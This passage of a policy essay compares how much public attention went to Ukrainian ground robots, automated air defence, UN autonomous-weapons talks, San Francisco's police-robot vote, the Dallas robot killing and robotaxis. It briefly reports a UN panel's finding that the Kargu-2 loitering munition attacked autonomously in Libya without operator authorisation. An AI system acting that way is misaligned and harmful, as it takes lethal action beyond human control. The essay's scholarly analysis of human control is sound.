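It is harder to tell whether people outside Ukraine and the defence press have argued about ground robots. Nobody seems to have counted articles on them as Tara McKelvey counted articles on drone strikes. There was some general coverage. *28 robôs, lança-granadas e explosivos* (Laranjeira, 2026), in the Portuguese business magazine *Executive Digest*, reported the Lyman assault on the day the news broke. James Chaney, an American army officer who works on military robots, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that aerial drones had "grabbed headlines" while a "quieter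 technological shift" took place on the ground. His impression is informed, but he would like ground robots to get more attention, and he did not measure the coverage.

Legislators have discussed related subjects. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which the political scientist Tom Watts submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry, discusses autonomy in weapons. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* reports that General Richard Barrons told the House of Commons Defence Committee about a planned network that uses AI to connect sensors with weapons. Neither example concerns the supply robots that make up nearly all of the growth in Ukraine.

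The length of the attention lag is therefore uncertain. If the lag started in January 2026, at about 7,500 missions a month, and news reports are enough to end it, it was close to zero. If only a series of legislative hearings specifically on ground robots can end it, it may still be continuing after eleven months, during which monthly missions have more than quadrupled.

### How use sets the standard of human control

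This period matters even when nothing goes wrong, according to Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) argues that armed forces have for decades been settling how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons through the way they design weapons, train crews and operate the equipment. Diplomats tend to treat this as a future problem, to be settled by agreement in advance. By the time they discuss a standard, soldiers in many countries already follow one that nobody wrote down or voted for.

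The main evidence is *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, which detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles. At least 89 states operate them. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems from around the world. They then examined several disasters in detail, including the shooting down of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. They also studied American Patriot batteries that hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

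In the 1960s, navies worried that sailors could not react quickly enough to low-flying missiles, so engineers automated more of the work. By the late 1970s, the American Phalanx gun could track and engage targets automatically, and its crew supervised it instead of aiming and firing. Supervising is often no easier, because operators may have nothing to do for hours and then only seconds to decide whether the machine is right.

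Bode and Watts argue that a person needs three things to exercise real control at that moment:

- an understanding of how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses
- enough knowledge of the situation to judge whether a target makes sense
- the time and ability to question the machine's answer

They found that crews often lacked all three. A person still approved the shot, but the approval was largely a formality. In Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that operators sometimes have as little as ten seconds, hardly enough time to check a target independently.

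This evidence is limited because Bode and Watts selected cases that ended in disaster, which can show how supervision fails but not how often. People also shot down the wrong aircraft before computers helped them. Air defence is unusual, too, because the targets are mostly missiles and aircraft, and a crew that waits may die. A government could accept ten-second decisions there and still refuse them for a machine that finds and attacks people on foot. The argument needs evidence that the lower standard spreads from one kind of weapon to others.

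*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) covers loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target, and software that suggests targets to commanders. Most makers of loitering munitions say that a person authorises each attack, but many of the weapons seem to have a dormant ability to attack without that authorisation. The Turkish Kargu-2 shows how difficult it is to check whether a person authorised an attack. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack autonomously the year before. Its maker replied that an operator performs every mission, although the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

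Ground robots are not among the three kinds of system that Bode analyses, and a soldier who steers a robot all the way to a trench has far more control than a Patriot crew. The theory is more useful for anticipating how units may use robots with AI. According to the Lowy Institute, the Ukrainian company DevDroid has added AI to its robots to detect and identify enemy soldiers for the operator. The operator sees the battlefield through a few cameras, over a link that may fail at any moment, and could easily come to rely on the AI's identification. If Bode is right, the way units use such robots over the next year or two will determine what counts as a proper check, even if nobody announces a policy.

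### The United Nations talks

States began debating autonomous weapons long before ground robots became common, so the attention lag for the subject as a whole was arguably negative. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Many want a rule requiring people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced that phrase in 2013.

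The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of seven states, including Austria, Belgium and Brazil, led the push to negotiate a binding agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons.

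*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in Geneva from a perspective that clearly favours a treaty. Supporters gave up a firm commitment to a binding agreement, hoping to win over Moscow and Washington. In the draft at about two in the morning on 21 November, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

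Under the final text, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it is binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable because the experts now have an instrument to draft but Russia and the United States can each still veto it.

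This debate did reach the general press. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* covered the collapse of the negotiations the same day. *The Washington Post* had reported in September on American and Russian efforts to weaken an earlier text.

But almost all of the 203,000 missions in Ukraine would probably fall outside a treaty produced by the talks. United Nations guidance defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A robot carrying water does not meet that definition even if it drives itself for 17 hours, and neither do the 28 robots at Lyman if people controlled them throughout.

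Bode's 2023 study found a similar gap at the UN. Diplomats ignored existing weapons with autonomous features, distanced themselves from them or spoke of them approvingly, but rarely examined how much control the crews had. Bode and Watts recommend bringing these control practices into the open before writing a standard. For ground robots, this could begin with, for example, separate monthly counts of armed and self-driving missions.

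### The case for moving fast

Ukrainian officials have a good argument for deploying ground robots without waiting for a debate. Farrell reports that the ministry says the robots let the army expose people at the front to as little danger as possible. Without a robot, water and ammunition usually have to be taken to the trenches by a soldier on foot or in a vehicle that Russian drones will find.

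If missions had stayed at January's level through November, robots would have completed about 83,000, but they completed about 120,000 more. Without those extra missions, soldiers would have had to make many of the journeys themselves, or their comrades would have gone without supplies or waited longer for evacuation. The number of lives saved is unknown, because the ministry publishes no estimate and robots also make trips that no commander would have ordered a person to make. Even if only one extra mission in a hundred prevented a death or serious injury, about 1,200 people would have been spared.

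Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, forecasts that units that use robots well could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026. However, the Lowy Institute points out that robots can't clear trenches or hold buildings as infantry can. The worry raised about American drones, that uncrewed weapons make it easier to start or prolong a fight, applies much less to a country defending itself from an invasion.

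The argument that ground robots save lives is strongest for those that carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. Armed robots also protect the soldiers who deploy them, but other people's lives depend on how the robots are controlled. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman. A person was piloting it remotely and could see that they were giving up. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender by itself, and faster deployment leaves less time to find out whether it can.

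The argument from wartime need is also weaker for armies that are not at war. Chaney reports that the US Army has cut two and a half years from the testing schedule of its supply robot, which it plans to move from remote control towards greater autonomy. Two companies are building eight prototypes each, and the army may later buy more than 2,000. Armies do have to prepare before a war starts, but American soldiers do not urgently need these robots in combat, so Congress has time to ask how much of the driving, and eventually the shooting, the robots will do by themselves.

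## Robotaxis and police robots: small deployments that drew wide attention

San Francisco argued about driverless cars for months when it had only about 550 of them, even though few people understand how the cars work. Complexity alone therefore can't explain why the public overlooked trading algorithms, military drones, recommender systems and ground robots, which also depend on technology that few people understand. Any other explanation needs the same check against deployments that people did notice, because a list of overlooked deployments can't show why the public overlooked them.

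The city's police robots were an even smaller deployment. In late 2022 the police owned 17 and had never used one to attack anyone, but a vote on what officers could do with them drew condemnation from abroad.

### The San Francisco vote on deadly force

San Francisco's police acquired most of their robots between 2010 and 2017, mainly to deal with bombs. Mission Local (2022), a neighbourhood news site, reported that 12 of the 17 worked. Officers steer them by remote control, so they are not autonomous. The city had never approved or prohibited the use of force by robot.

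A state law made it decide. Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which California's governor signed in September 2021, covers 15 categories of "military equipment", including remotely piloted ground vehicles, whether or not they came from the military. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. The police write a policy on what each type of equipment can do, what it costs and how officers may use it. They post the policy online at least 30 days before any public hearing.
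2. The body that oversees the police, which in San Francisco is the elected Board of Supervisors, discusses the policy in open session, hears public comment and votes.
3. If the overseeing body hasn't approved existing equipment within 180 days of receiving the policy, the police must stop using it.
4. Every year the police publish a report on how they used the equipment and hold a public meeting, and the overseeing body votes on whether to renew its approval.

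The San Francisco police's first draft did not mention deadly force by robots. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the supervisors' rules committee, added a sentence to rule it out: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." The police replaced it with one allowing robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. Peskin accepted this after the police argued that such situations could arise.

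The committee took up the policy on six dates between July and mid-November 2022. Mission Local reported on the robot clause a week before the full board was due to vote. The official record in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) shows how quickly things moved after that:

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | 8–3 | Supervisors allow deadly force by robot, if officers have tried or ruled out alternatives and one of three senior commanders agrees |
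| 6 December | 8–3 | Supervisors replace that clause with a ban |
| 6 December | 11–0 | They pass the amended policy |
| 13 December | 10–1 | They pass it finally |

Five of the eight supervisors who had voted for the policy on 29 November, Peskin among them, voted for the ban a week later.

Between the first vote and the reversal, the police tried to calm people down. *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said the department had no plans to put guns on robots. A robot might, however, carry a potentially lethal explosive charge to breach a building or disable a violent person. On 5 December, more than 100 people protested at City Hall, according to *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, which also mentions doubts about whether the first vote had met the state's transparency rules.

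San Francisco ordinances must pass two votes, so the protesters needed only to change some supervisors' minds before the second vote the following Tuesday. The supervisors also sent the question back to committee, and Fortune (2022) noted that they could still allow deadly force by robots in limited cases later. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted online, keeps the ban.

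AB 481 does not explain all of this, since the same law produced much less elsewhere. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that tracks how police forces comply, found that some local bodies "rubber stamped" policies and reports without comment, though others took the job seriously (AFSC, 2025). An activist from the group told Mission Local that, as far as she knew, most police policies didn't mention robots. The procedure guaranteed a document and a vote, but somebody still had to read the document and find something alarming in it.

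A killer robot also alarms people unusually easily. The draft sent to the San Francisco supervisors left out 375 semi-automatic rifles, which the police chief classed as standard equipment. Critics objected to that omission too, but people came to City Hall over the robots. Yet an officer was surely far more likely to shoot someone with a rifle than to send in a robot with a bomb.

### Dallas, where nobody voted

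Police had killed a man with a robot once before, in Dallas on 7 July 2016. A gunman shot dead five police officers and then held out in a college building. After a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation, the police chief, David Brown, asked for a plan that would not expose another officer to fire. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that officers improvised one in 15 to 20 minutes. They put a pound of C-4 explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot to the other side of a wall from the gunman, and detonated the explosive.

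Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that American police had never used a robot to kill before. The department had not planned for such a use. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* reports that the training records the site obtained were seven slides from 2003, which did not mention using the robot as a weapon. Brown said he would do it again. More than a year after the killing, a grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

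The Dallas killing was an almost perfect example of Birkland's potential focusing event, because it was sudden and everybody learned of it at once. Yet six years later San Francisco's police, who owned robots from the same manufacturer, still had no rule on the use of force by robots. By their own account, they first wrote one because AB 481 required it. In San Francisco at least, that requirement and a hypothetical death led to a rule within months, which the actual death in Dallas had not done.

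Part of the reason may be that the public learned of the method only after the Dallas police had used it. Critics could object, but they had no upcoming vote to influence. Many people also had little sympathy for the gunman, which probably made it harder to campaign against the method.

### Robotaxis at 553 cars

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. In the summer of 2023, two companies ran them in San Francisco. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had permission for 303 cars in the city, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 250.

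A robotaxi company needed a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for its cars and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for its passenger service. Cruise and Waymo could already give free driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides at night in some areas, while Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board. Both companies now wanted to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

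The commission's vote came after months of delay and six and a half hours of public comment. Every member of the city's Board of Supervisors opposed the expansion. Mission Local (2023) reported that over a year and a half, the San Francisco fire department had logged 55 cases of driverless cars getting in its way, for instance by blocking fire engines inside their stations. The city's transport agency had logged 600 incidents since June 2022, or about ten a week, mostly unexpected stops and other disruption to traffic. Taxi drivers and several unions feared job losses, although two unions that expected work from Cruise spoke in favour of the expansion.

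On 10 August the commissioners approved both permits by three votes to one. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer for Cruise until 2021. In the commission's announcement (CPUC (2023)), Reynolds said he believed in the technology's potential but conceded that the data to compare it with human drivers did not yet exist. The dissenter, Genevieve Shiroma, had wanted the companies to explain first how they would keep their cars away from emergencies.

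So the robotaxi opponents did not get what they wanted, despite the wide attention. The outcome may have differed from that of the police robots because different officials voted. San Francisco's supervisors answer to the city's voters, whereas the commissioners are appointed by the governor and serve the whole state.

People in San Francisco were arguing about robotaxis before the city had 1,000 of them, so the attention lag there was negative if it is measured from that point. Public crash records are part of the reason. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report serious crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Mondaq lists deaths, trips to hospital and collisions with pedestrians among the events that trigger a report. It also describes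 a plan to turn the order into a permanent rule, as the order was then due to expire in April 2026. NHTSA publishes the reports as data files that anyone can download.

The order has since been loosened a little. In June 2025, the deadline for companies to report the worst crashes went from one day to five, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A bigger gap is that the order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a robotaxi that stalls in front of a fire engine without hitting anything. San Francisco knew about those cases mainly because its firefighters wrote them down.

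### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the permit vote, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in central San Francisco and fled. The pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before stopping again.

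Cruise's representatives met DMV officials the next day. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video they showed ended at the first stop, and they did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shared the material proactively.

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its robotaxis across the United States, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

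The city had lost the permit fight in August, but because Cruise operated under permits, the DMV could take them away in a day. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney again asked the commission to reverse its decision. It also helped that more than one agency was investigating the collision. With a single regulator, the shorter video might have stood as the record for much longer.

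### Waymo in 2026

Waymo kept operating, and its service is now ordinary in much of San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimate of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in and around the city, up from 250 in August 2023. The fleet therefore doubled about every 16 months, close to the rate for Facebook's News Feed in its early years, though the service area has grown well beyond the city limits. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

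Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars nationally in October and was reportedly aiming for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The fleet would have to double every six months to reach that target.

Some of the coverage has become routine. When Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, Fox Business put the story in its lifestyle section (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). But regulators remain interested. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly deal with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, 2026, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking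 Push* (2026) described federal work on new safety requirements for how the cars behave on the road.

San Francisco's firefighters had made the same complaint in 2023. The complaint took about three years to get from the fire department's log to the top of the federal regulator, which is slow, but the issue remained visible in the meantime. Public interest may well have fallen as people got used to the cars, but we would need to count news articles to tell.

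### What made these deployments visible

Robotaxis were easy to notice because they drove on public streets, whereas the supply robots in Ukraine work where few civilians can go. A resident stuck behind a stalled car could see that it belonged to Cruise, photograph it and complain about the company by name. Permit hearings were scheduled in advance, so reporters could preview them and opponents had a deadline. Crash reports and the city's logs also provided figures.

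The police robots help separate these reasons because only some of them applied. Hardly anyone ever saw one of the robots, and there were no injuries to report, but there was a well-known operator and a scheduled vote. The Dallas case involved a well-known operator and a death but no vote, and it was also national news. Wide attention therefore doesn't require a street that anyone can watch or a scheduled decision. A scheduled decision seems to give people who are already paying attention a way to change something.

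Knowing who operates a system can't be enough to draw wide attention, since people knew who ran Facebook's feed and whose drones were over Pakistan. That knowledge matters more when people can also connect the operator to something specific it did, such as putting a car in a particular junction or a clause in a particular policy.

Three cases can't settle this, especially since two come from San Francisco, which has an unusual number of technology reporters, civil liberties groups and residents who follow the industry closely. The cases are also included here because people noticed them. The California towns that approved their police equipment without comment suggest that similar procedures often go unnoticed.

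### Was the attention in proportion to the harm?

Judged by injuries alone, the attention to robotaxis and police robots was disproportionate. San Francisco's police robots had hurt no one, while American drones had killed well over a thousand people before the press argued much about whether the strikes were legal. Roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads, nearly all in crashes that involve only human drivers. Even the October 2023 collision that people remember as the Cruise collision began with a human driver.

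Current data also suggest that robotaxis are fairly safe. Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter without a driver by October 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company's latest figures show no loss of its advantage as it grows. Those are the company's own figures, and deaths are still too rare to check them against. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers covering Waymo's 200 million miles a year would be expected to produce

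200 × 1.2 / 100 = 2.4 deaths

With an average of 2.4 deaths a year, there would still be about a 9% chance of a year with none. Comparisons therefore have to rely on less serious crashes, which are more common but harder to compare with human drivers' records because people often don't report minor ones.

There is still a good case for the early attention. In August 2023, even a commissioner who voted for the permits accepted that nobody could yet compare the cars with human drivers. The complaint about emergency vehicles was right, and Cruise turned out to have a serious problem with how its cars behaved after a crash. Changing course also did little harm. If robotaxis are much safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to deaths they would have prevented, but delaying 553 cars by a few months could have led to very few. The same delay to a fleet of 20,000 would be much more serious.

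Even with this attention, people were more likely to miss harms that build slowly. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Those miles add to traffic even if the cars never hit anything, but an empty car in a traffic jam looks much like any other. The figure comes from data that companies must file with the state, but it was a specialist newsletter that reported it.

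## What kept deployments out of view and what brought them into it

Fast growth alone doesn't keep a deployment out of public view. Facebook's News Feed audience and Waymo's fleet around San Francisco both doubled about every 15 or 16 months. People took roughly thirteen years to start arguing at length about how the feed ranks posts, but they were already arguing about robotaxis when the city had only a few hundred.

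| Case | Growth | Attention lag | What raised attention | Policy result | Did attention last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | US share volume doubled about every 3.5 years, 2003–2009 | 1–2 years from half of volume; 11 from the 1998 rule | Front-page story in 2009, flash crash in 2010, *Flash Boys* in 2014 | Crash safeguards within months; order database after ten years | Faded after 2014 |
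| Drone strikes | Strikes in Pakistan doubled about every 8 months, 2007–2010 | Almost none for news reports; 2 years for sustained argument | Killing of a US citizen, "kill list" articles, 2013 filibuster | Presidential rules and published totals, which later presidents could cancel | Faded; coverage of Somalia is patchy |
| Social media feeds | News Feed's audience doubled about every 15 months, 2006–2014 | About 13 years for ranking itself | Leaked Facebook documents in 2021 | EU Digital Services Act | Kept returning, mostly about privacy, disinformation or children |
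| Ground robots in Ukraine | Missions doubled about every 4.4 months, January–October 2026 | Near zero for news reports; 11 months so far for hearings | Official monthly figures, the Lyman assault | None specific to supply robots | Too early to tell |
| Robotaxis | Waymo's San Francisco fleet doubled about every 16 months, 2023–2026 | Negative | Blocked streets, permit hearings, the Cruise collision | Wider permits, then the suspension of Cruise | Yes among regulators; unclear among the public |
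| Police robots | 17 robots, most of them from 2010–2017 | Negative: the argument came before any use of force | A public vote that state law required | Ban on deadly force | Briefly, but the ban remains |

The gap between feeds and robotaxis is too large to result from the choice of definitions. The other lags are less certain, and their order could easily change with a different starting point or definition of sustained discussion.

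### Eight possible explanations

Eight features of a deployment could plausibly keep the public and policymakers from noticing it. A feature is a better explanation if the first four deployments had it and the robotaxis and police robots did not. The entries below are rough judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Feature | Trading | Drone strikes | Feeds | Ground robots | Robotaxis | Police robots |
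|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Thin or distant harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Small steps with no dated decision | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Technical venues and language | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Nothing visible to the user | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Popular benefits | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
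| Competition from bigger news | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate about a more dramatic future version | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The deployments that escaped attention differed most clearly from those that drew it in that their harms were thinly spread or distant and they grew in small steps. Secrecy would distinguish the two groups almost as well if Ukraine were not an exception.

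### Secrecy

Secrecy did more to hide the effects of drones, trading software and social network ranking than to hide their existence. The drone programme was officially secret, yet American newspapers mentioned drones several times a week in 2009. Reporters could learn that a missile had hit a house, but could not easily learn who had died or why the CIA had chosen the target. Trading firms and social networks kept details such as source code and ranking weights to themselves, but nobody hid that software was trading shares or choosing posts.

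Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown faster than any of these, and the government has published the figures. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) lists the number of missions for each month from January to July and for the first 20 days of August. It adds that Ukraine had already contracted for more than 22,000 robots in 2026, nearly twice the figure for the whole of 2025. Rapid growth without much debate therefore doesn't require secrecy. This example would be weaker if ground robots had received plenty of coverage that nobody has counted. But algorithmic trading supports the same conclusion, since the SEC adopted the main rules for it in public.

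The robotaxis and police robots were mostly not secret, because California requires police to publish their equipment policies and robotaxi companies to report serious crashes. However, Cruise briefly withheld part of a video, according to the state's motor vehicle department.

### Thin or distant harm

Deployments tended to stay out of view when any harm they did was spread thinly over many people or happened far from most of the public. Races between fast traders cost an ordinary investor too little to notice on any one trade, and any effect of recommender systems on political attitudes is small and spread over a great many people. American drones killed people in parts of Pakistan that few reporters could reach. Ground robots fit this pattern less well, because their main effect so far is to keep Ukrainian soldiers out of danger, but whatever harm they do happens at a front line far from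 most foreign readers. Robotaxis, by contrast, blocked fire engines in the middle of San Francisco, and any killing by the city's police using robots would also have happened in the city.

Comparisons within a single case are more convincing, because the technology and its operator stay much the same. The flash crash made the front pages, but the daily cost of races to trade at stale prices did not. Newspapers wrote far more about the legality of drone strikes after one killed an American citizen. People in San Francisco complained about stalled robotaxis, but the miles the cars drive empty, which add a little to everybody's traffic, have mostly interested specialists.

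Distance may matter mainly because it stops people from hearing about the harm. Support for drone strikes fell by almost half when Sarah Kreps's survey questions mentioned possible civilian deaths, so Americans were not indifferent to deaths abroad. Taeku Lee, a Harvard political scientist who studies corporate scandals with Pepper Culpepper, expected stories about individual victims to move opinion more than plain accounts of what a company had done. But he told Grossmann in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026) that their experiments found little difference. This result may not carry over from corporate scandals to war, but it suggests that a clear account of who did what can be enough to move opinion.

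### Small steps and technical venues

Nobody had to decide in public whether drone strikes, ranked feeds or ground robots should reach the scale they did. Presidents extended the strikes to new countries under a 2001 law. Social networks adjust their ranking weights without announcing each change, and in Ukraine one brigade after another adopted ground robots. By contrast, the robotaxi permits and the police policy each came to a vote on a known date.

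Bode and Watts found that gradual automation can continue even after specialists see a problem with it. Experts' concerns about air defence crews have led armed forces to change some operating practices, but not to seriously reconsider adding more automation. An article in E-International Relations makes a similar argument about remote warfare, where practices that weaken human control gradually become accepted.

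A decision with a specific date can still escape public attention. Few people outside finance noticed when the SEC voted on Regulation NMS in 2005, probably in part because the rule's language was technical. That explanation works for trading and partly for feeds, but not for drones, since anyone can understand a missile strike.

Most people would find a utilities commission about as obscure as the SEC, but the commission's hearing on robotaxi permits still drew hours of public comment. People are apparently willing to sit through a technical hearing about something they have encountered on the street.

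The insiders in a quiet venue can come from labor as well as business. The journal issue that Morgan and Ibsen edited includes a study of Denmark, where trade union leaders and business representatives settle many issues together through personal networks, away from voters. Groups that might otherwise alert the public may have good reasons to keep an issue quiet if they already take part in the decisions.

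### What users see and what they like

Only two of the four quiet cases can be explained by the system being hidden from the people directly involved. Brokers' statements don't show the cost of latency arbitrage, and Facebook users couldn't see which posts the ranking had left out, but drone crews and Ukrainian soldiers can see their machines. The explanation fits all four cases if it means hidden from the general public, but then it also fits the police robots, which drew attention even though hardly anyone in San Francisco had seen one.

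People also seem slower to question a system they like. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) describes this political advantage as platform power. A company such as Amazon or Google becomes so much a part of people's routines that politicians hesitate to regulate it, for fear of annoying its users. The company doesn't need to threaten anyone, and lobbying is not its main source of influence. Its advantage weakens when an event sets users' interests against the company's or makes them think as citizens rather than consumers, as when Facebook's users began to worry about its influence on elections.

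Platform power requires many users, which may explain some of the difference between feeds and robotaxis. Few people in San Francisco relied on robotaxis in 2023, so politicians could oppose them with little political risk. Opposing them is probably riskier now that Waymo is an ordinary service in much of the city. Still, Culpepper and Thelen's argument is mainly conceptual, and it better explains why politicians avoid making rules than why the public isn't paying attention.

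Drones and ground robots are popular for a different reason. They keep a country's own soldiers out of danger. The Ukrainian ministry says every robot mission potentially saves lives. Police robots also protect officers by approaching bombs in their place, but the plan to let the robots kill people still met opposition.

### Bigger news and more dramatic futures

It is hard to test whether bigger news keeps deployments out of view, because there is always bigger news. High-frequency trading was near its peak during the worst financial crisis in decades, and ground robots are used in the same war as aerial drones, which get most of the headlines. But the San Francisco supervisors' vote on police robots made news abroad even during the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

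Related stories about the same companies are more likely to have distracted people from the ranking of social media feeds than a single event, which could not have done so for thirteen years. Privacy, disinformation and harm to children each took up time in hearings and space in newspapers that might have gone to ranking.

A more dramatic future version of a technology can also draw debate away from the version already in use. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years discussing a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets, but nearly all the missions in Ukraine would fall outside it. Rand Paul's filibuster was about a hypothetical drone strike on American soil, and it changed nothing for people in Pakistan. Automated trading and algorithmic feeds had no comparable future version. The police robots count against this explanation, because the prospect of robots killing people drew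 attention to machines the city had owned for years.

Critics of AI companies similarly complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, their readers rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the largest experiment did not reproduce that result.

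Distraction may be more of a problem for institutions than for individuals, who can easily worry about two things at once. A diplomatic conference has a fixed number of hours, so time spent on one issue is unavailable for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise.

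### What ended the quiet

Officials responded most quickly to accidents. The Senate held a hearing on the flash crash within the month, and California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the collision. But officials tend to address the accident and not the rest of the deployment. The SEC had new safeguards against crashes in place within months, while the everyday cost of fast trading went unmeasured for another decade.

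Leaks mattered most where the operator held the records. The articles about Obama's "kill list" and the Facebook documents both revealed what insiders had known for years. Neither fits Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which requires policymakers and the public to learn of it at virtually the same time. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) proposes dropping that condition, as well as the requirement that the harm be concentrated in one place or community. This broader definition fits leaks much better, but it makes it harder to predict which events will qualify.

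Independent counts seldom started a public debate by themselves. Most news outlets took little interest in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's drone data until leaks made drones a major story. The San Francisco fire department's log became useful once the robotaxi companies applied for wider permits.

Litigation has drawn public attention to some deployments but not others. The trials over addictive design that began in Los Angeles in early 2026 put endless scrolling and autoplay in the news. In the trading case, federal courts struck down a registration rule and a funding plan, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed.

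Mandatory public decisions are the only trigger described here that drew attention before anyone had been hurt, as with San Francisco's police robots. They do not do so reliably, since other places in California approved their policies under the same law without comment.

### Scandals and the people who use them

Culpepper's earlier work explained how business prevails while an issue gets little public attention. Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash* is about how corporate scandals can interrupt that. They argue that a scandal releases "latent opinion", the political scientist V. O. Key's term for concerns that people already hold but politicians can't yet see. In *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, an interview with Gultasli, Culpepper compares scandals to earthquakes, which release built-up pressure. Between 1880 and 1900, American lawmakers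 proposed about 200 food hygiene laws, all of which failed. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the meatpacking industry, and federal regulation of food followed.

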